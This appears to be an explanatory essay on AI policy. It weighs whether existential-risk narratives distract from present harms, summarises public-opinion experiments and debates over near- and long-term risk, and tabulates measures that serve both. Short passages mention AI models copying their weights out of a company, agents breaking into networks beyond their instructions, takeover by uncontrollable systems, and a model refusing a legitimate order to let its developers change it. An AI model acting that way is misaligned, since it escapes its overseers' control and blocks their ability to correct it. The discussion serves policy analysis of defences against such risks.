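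In reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk. Its main principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This answers people who want to ignore unlikely disasters altogether, but not O'Shaughnessy, who agreed that governments could deal with both risks in theory and pointed out that officials have limited time, money and political influence.

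### What happened when researchers tested it?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples by gender and political ideology and registered their predictions in advance.

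Participants were split into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

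The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares the group that read existential headlines with the group that read none.

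| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 | Up 0.12, not significant after correction |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Down 0.42, just short of significance after correction | Up 0.11, not significant |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | Up 0.36, not significant after correction | Up 0.07, not significant |

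The correction is necessary because researchers who test many hypotheses will find some apparent effects by chance, and Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Only one of the six results, the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, points toward distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

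This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make the public forget present harms. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because Hoes and Gilardi studied the public, not officials. Participants could rate both risks highly without having to choose between them, while a minister with one team of analysts has to decide what they work on. Reading five headlines is also very different from spending years in meetings with people who expect superintelligence. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

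Researchers could study directly whether superintelligence distracts agencies from current AI by comparing how they divide their staff, budgets and meetings before and after they start working on superintelligence. The little evidence from Washington does not support a simple claim of distraction, since the Super Intelligence Force has so far worked mostly on current AI.

### How sharp is the divide?

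*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) described AI experts as divided into "presentists" and "futurists" and argued that the dispute was a poor use of their attention. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) went further and called the perceived separation a mistake. It argued that people who worry about distant risks should care about present policy, because today's rules and research could shape what happens later, and that people who work on present problems could learn from the first group's forecasting and contingency planning.

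Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the single division with four separate scales:

- **Capabilities**: how advanced is the AI?
- **Impacts**: how far into the future do the effects extend?
- **Certainty**: how well do people understand the problem?
- **Extremity**: how large is the harm?

A government's use of current AI to watch its citizens is a near-term problem on the first scale. But if the surveillance makes it impossible to vote that government out, the effects could last for generations. An analyst who labels the case "near-term" may never consider those effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected cases like this, in which today's technology has lasting effects.

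The single division also leads people to argue past each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how the computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to refute Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, although Bostrom's argument had never assumed that it would come soon. They actually disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and useful now.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) challenges the idea that only superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe. In the familiar "decisive" scenario, one abrupt event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable system, destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the "accumulative" scenario, smaller disruptions weaken society over many years until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to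 a major effect.

Kasirzadeh's main illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might cope with any one of these problems, but together they could make each other worse, for example if unemployment increased the audience for propaganda while distrust made it harder to organize a response to an attack.

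This thought experiment does not show how likely such a collapse is, and banks and power companies often strengthen their systems after an attack. Even so, the thought experiment exposes a weakness in threat assessments that cover cybercrime, propaganda and pandemics in separate chapters. Even if each chapter is accurate, nobody may have examined how the threats interact. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that present-day AI could worsen other existential risks without becoming superintelligent.

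These arguments show that the two risks are connected, but analysts still have good reasons to assess them separately. A gang using a chatbot leaves different evidence than a system escaping its operators, and the two call for partly different defenses.

### Which measures serve both risks?

Protecting a model's weights helps against both risks. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's supervision. The controls that stop a spy from stealing the weights can also stop a model from copying itself out of the company. They don't help when the weights are already available for anyone to download.

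Testing before release also serves both, provided developers test how a model behaves as well as what it can do.

An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 combines several such measures. The order (Federal Register, 2026) calls for stronger government and private computer systems and for protecting American technology from theft by adversaries. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, adds that the order sets up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and classified tests of AI models. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), it also encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. These passages are mainly about outside attackers,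 but better-protected networks would also help against an agent that broke in without being asked.

| Measure | Use against misuse | Use against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Stops thieves from running the model without safeguards | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere |
| Testing before release | Shows how much a model could help an attacker | Shows what a model could do against its operators, if testers also study its behavior |
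| Strengthening networks | Keeps out hackers | Keeps out agents that exceed their instructions |
| Checking customers' identities | Keeps some criminals from using a model | Almost none |
| Labeling AI-generated media | Helps people recognize propaganda | Almost none |
| A reliable way to shut down a model | Little, if attackers run their own copy | Essential |
| Limits on AI doing AI research | Little in the short term | Could slow or prevent an intelligence recursion |

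Officials do not have to agree about superintelligence to support the first three measures. *Bridging the gap* recommends what lawyers call an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. One official could pay for better protection of model weights because of Chinese spies and another because of rogue AI. They would need to discuss their reasons only when choosing details, such as whether guards should watch the staff, the model or both.

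A few measures reduce one risk and increase the other. If developers train a model to obey its operators in everything, they are less likely to lose control of it, but a hostile government that steals it gets a weapon that obeys every order. If they train it to refuse harmful orders, it is less useful to a thief, but it may refuse a legitimate order that it mistakes for a harmful one, including an order to let its developers change it. A law that requires only "safe AI" does not tell developers how to balance the two risks.
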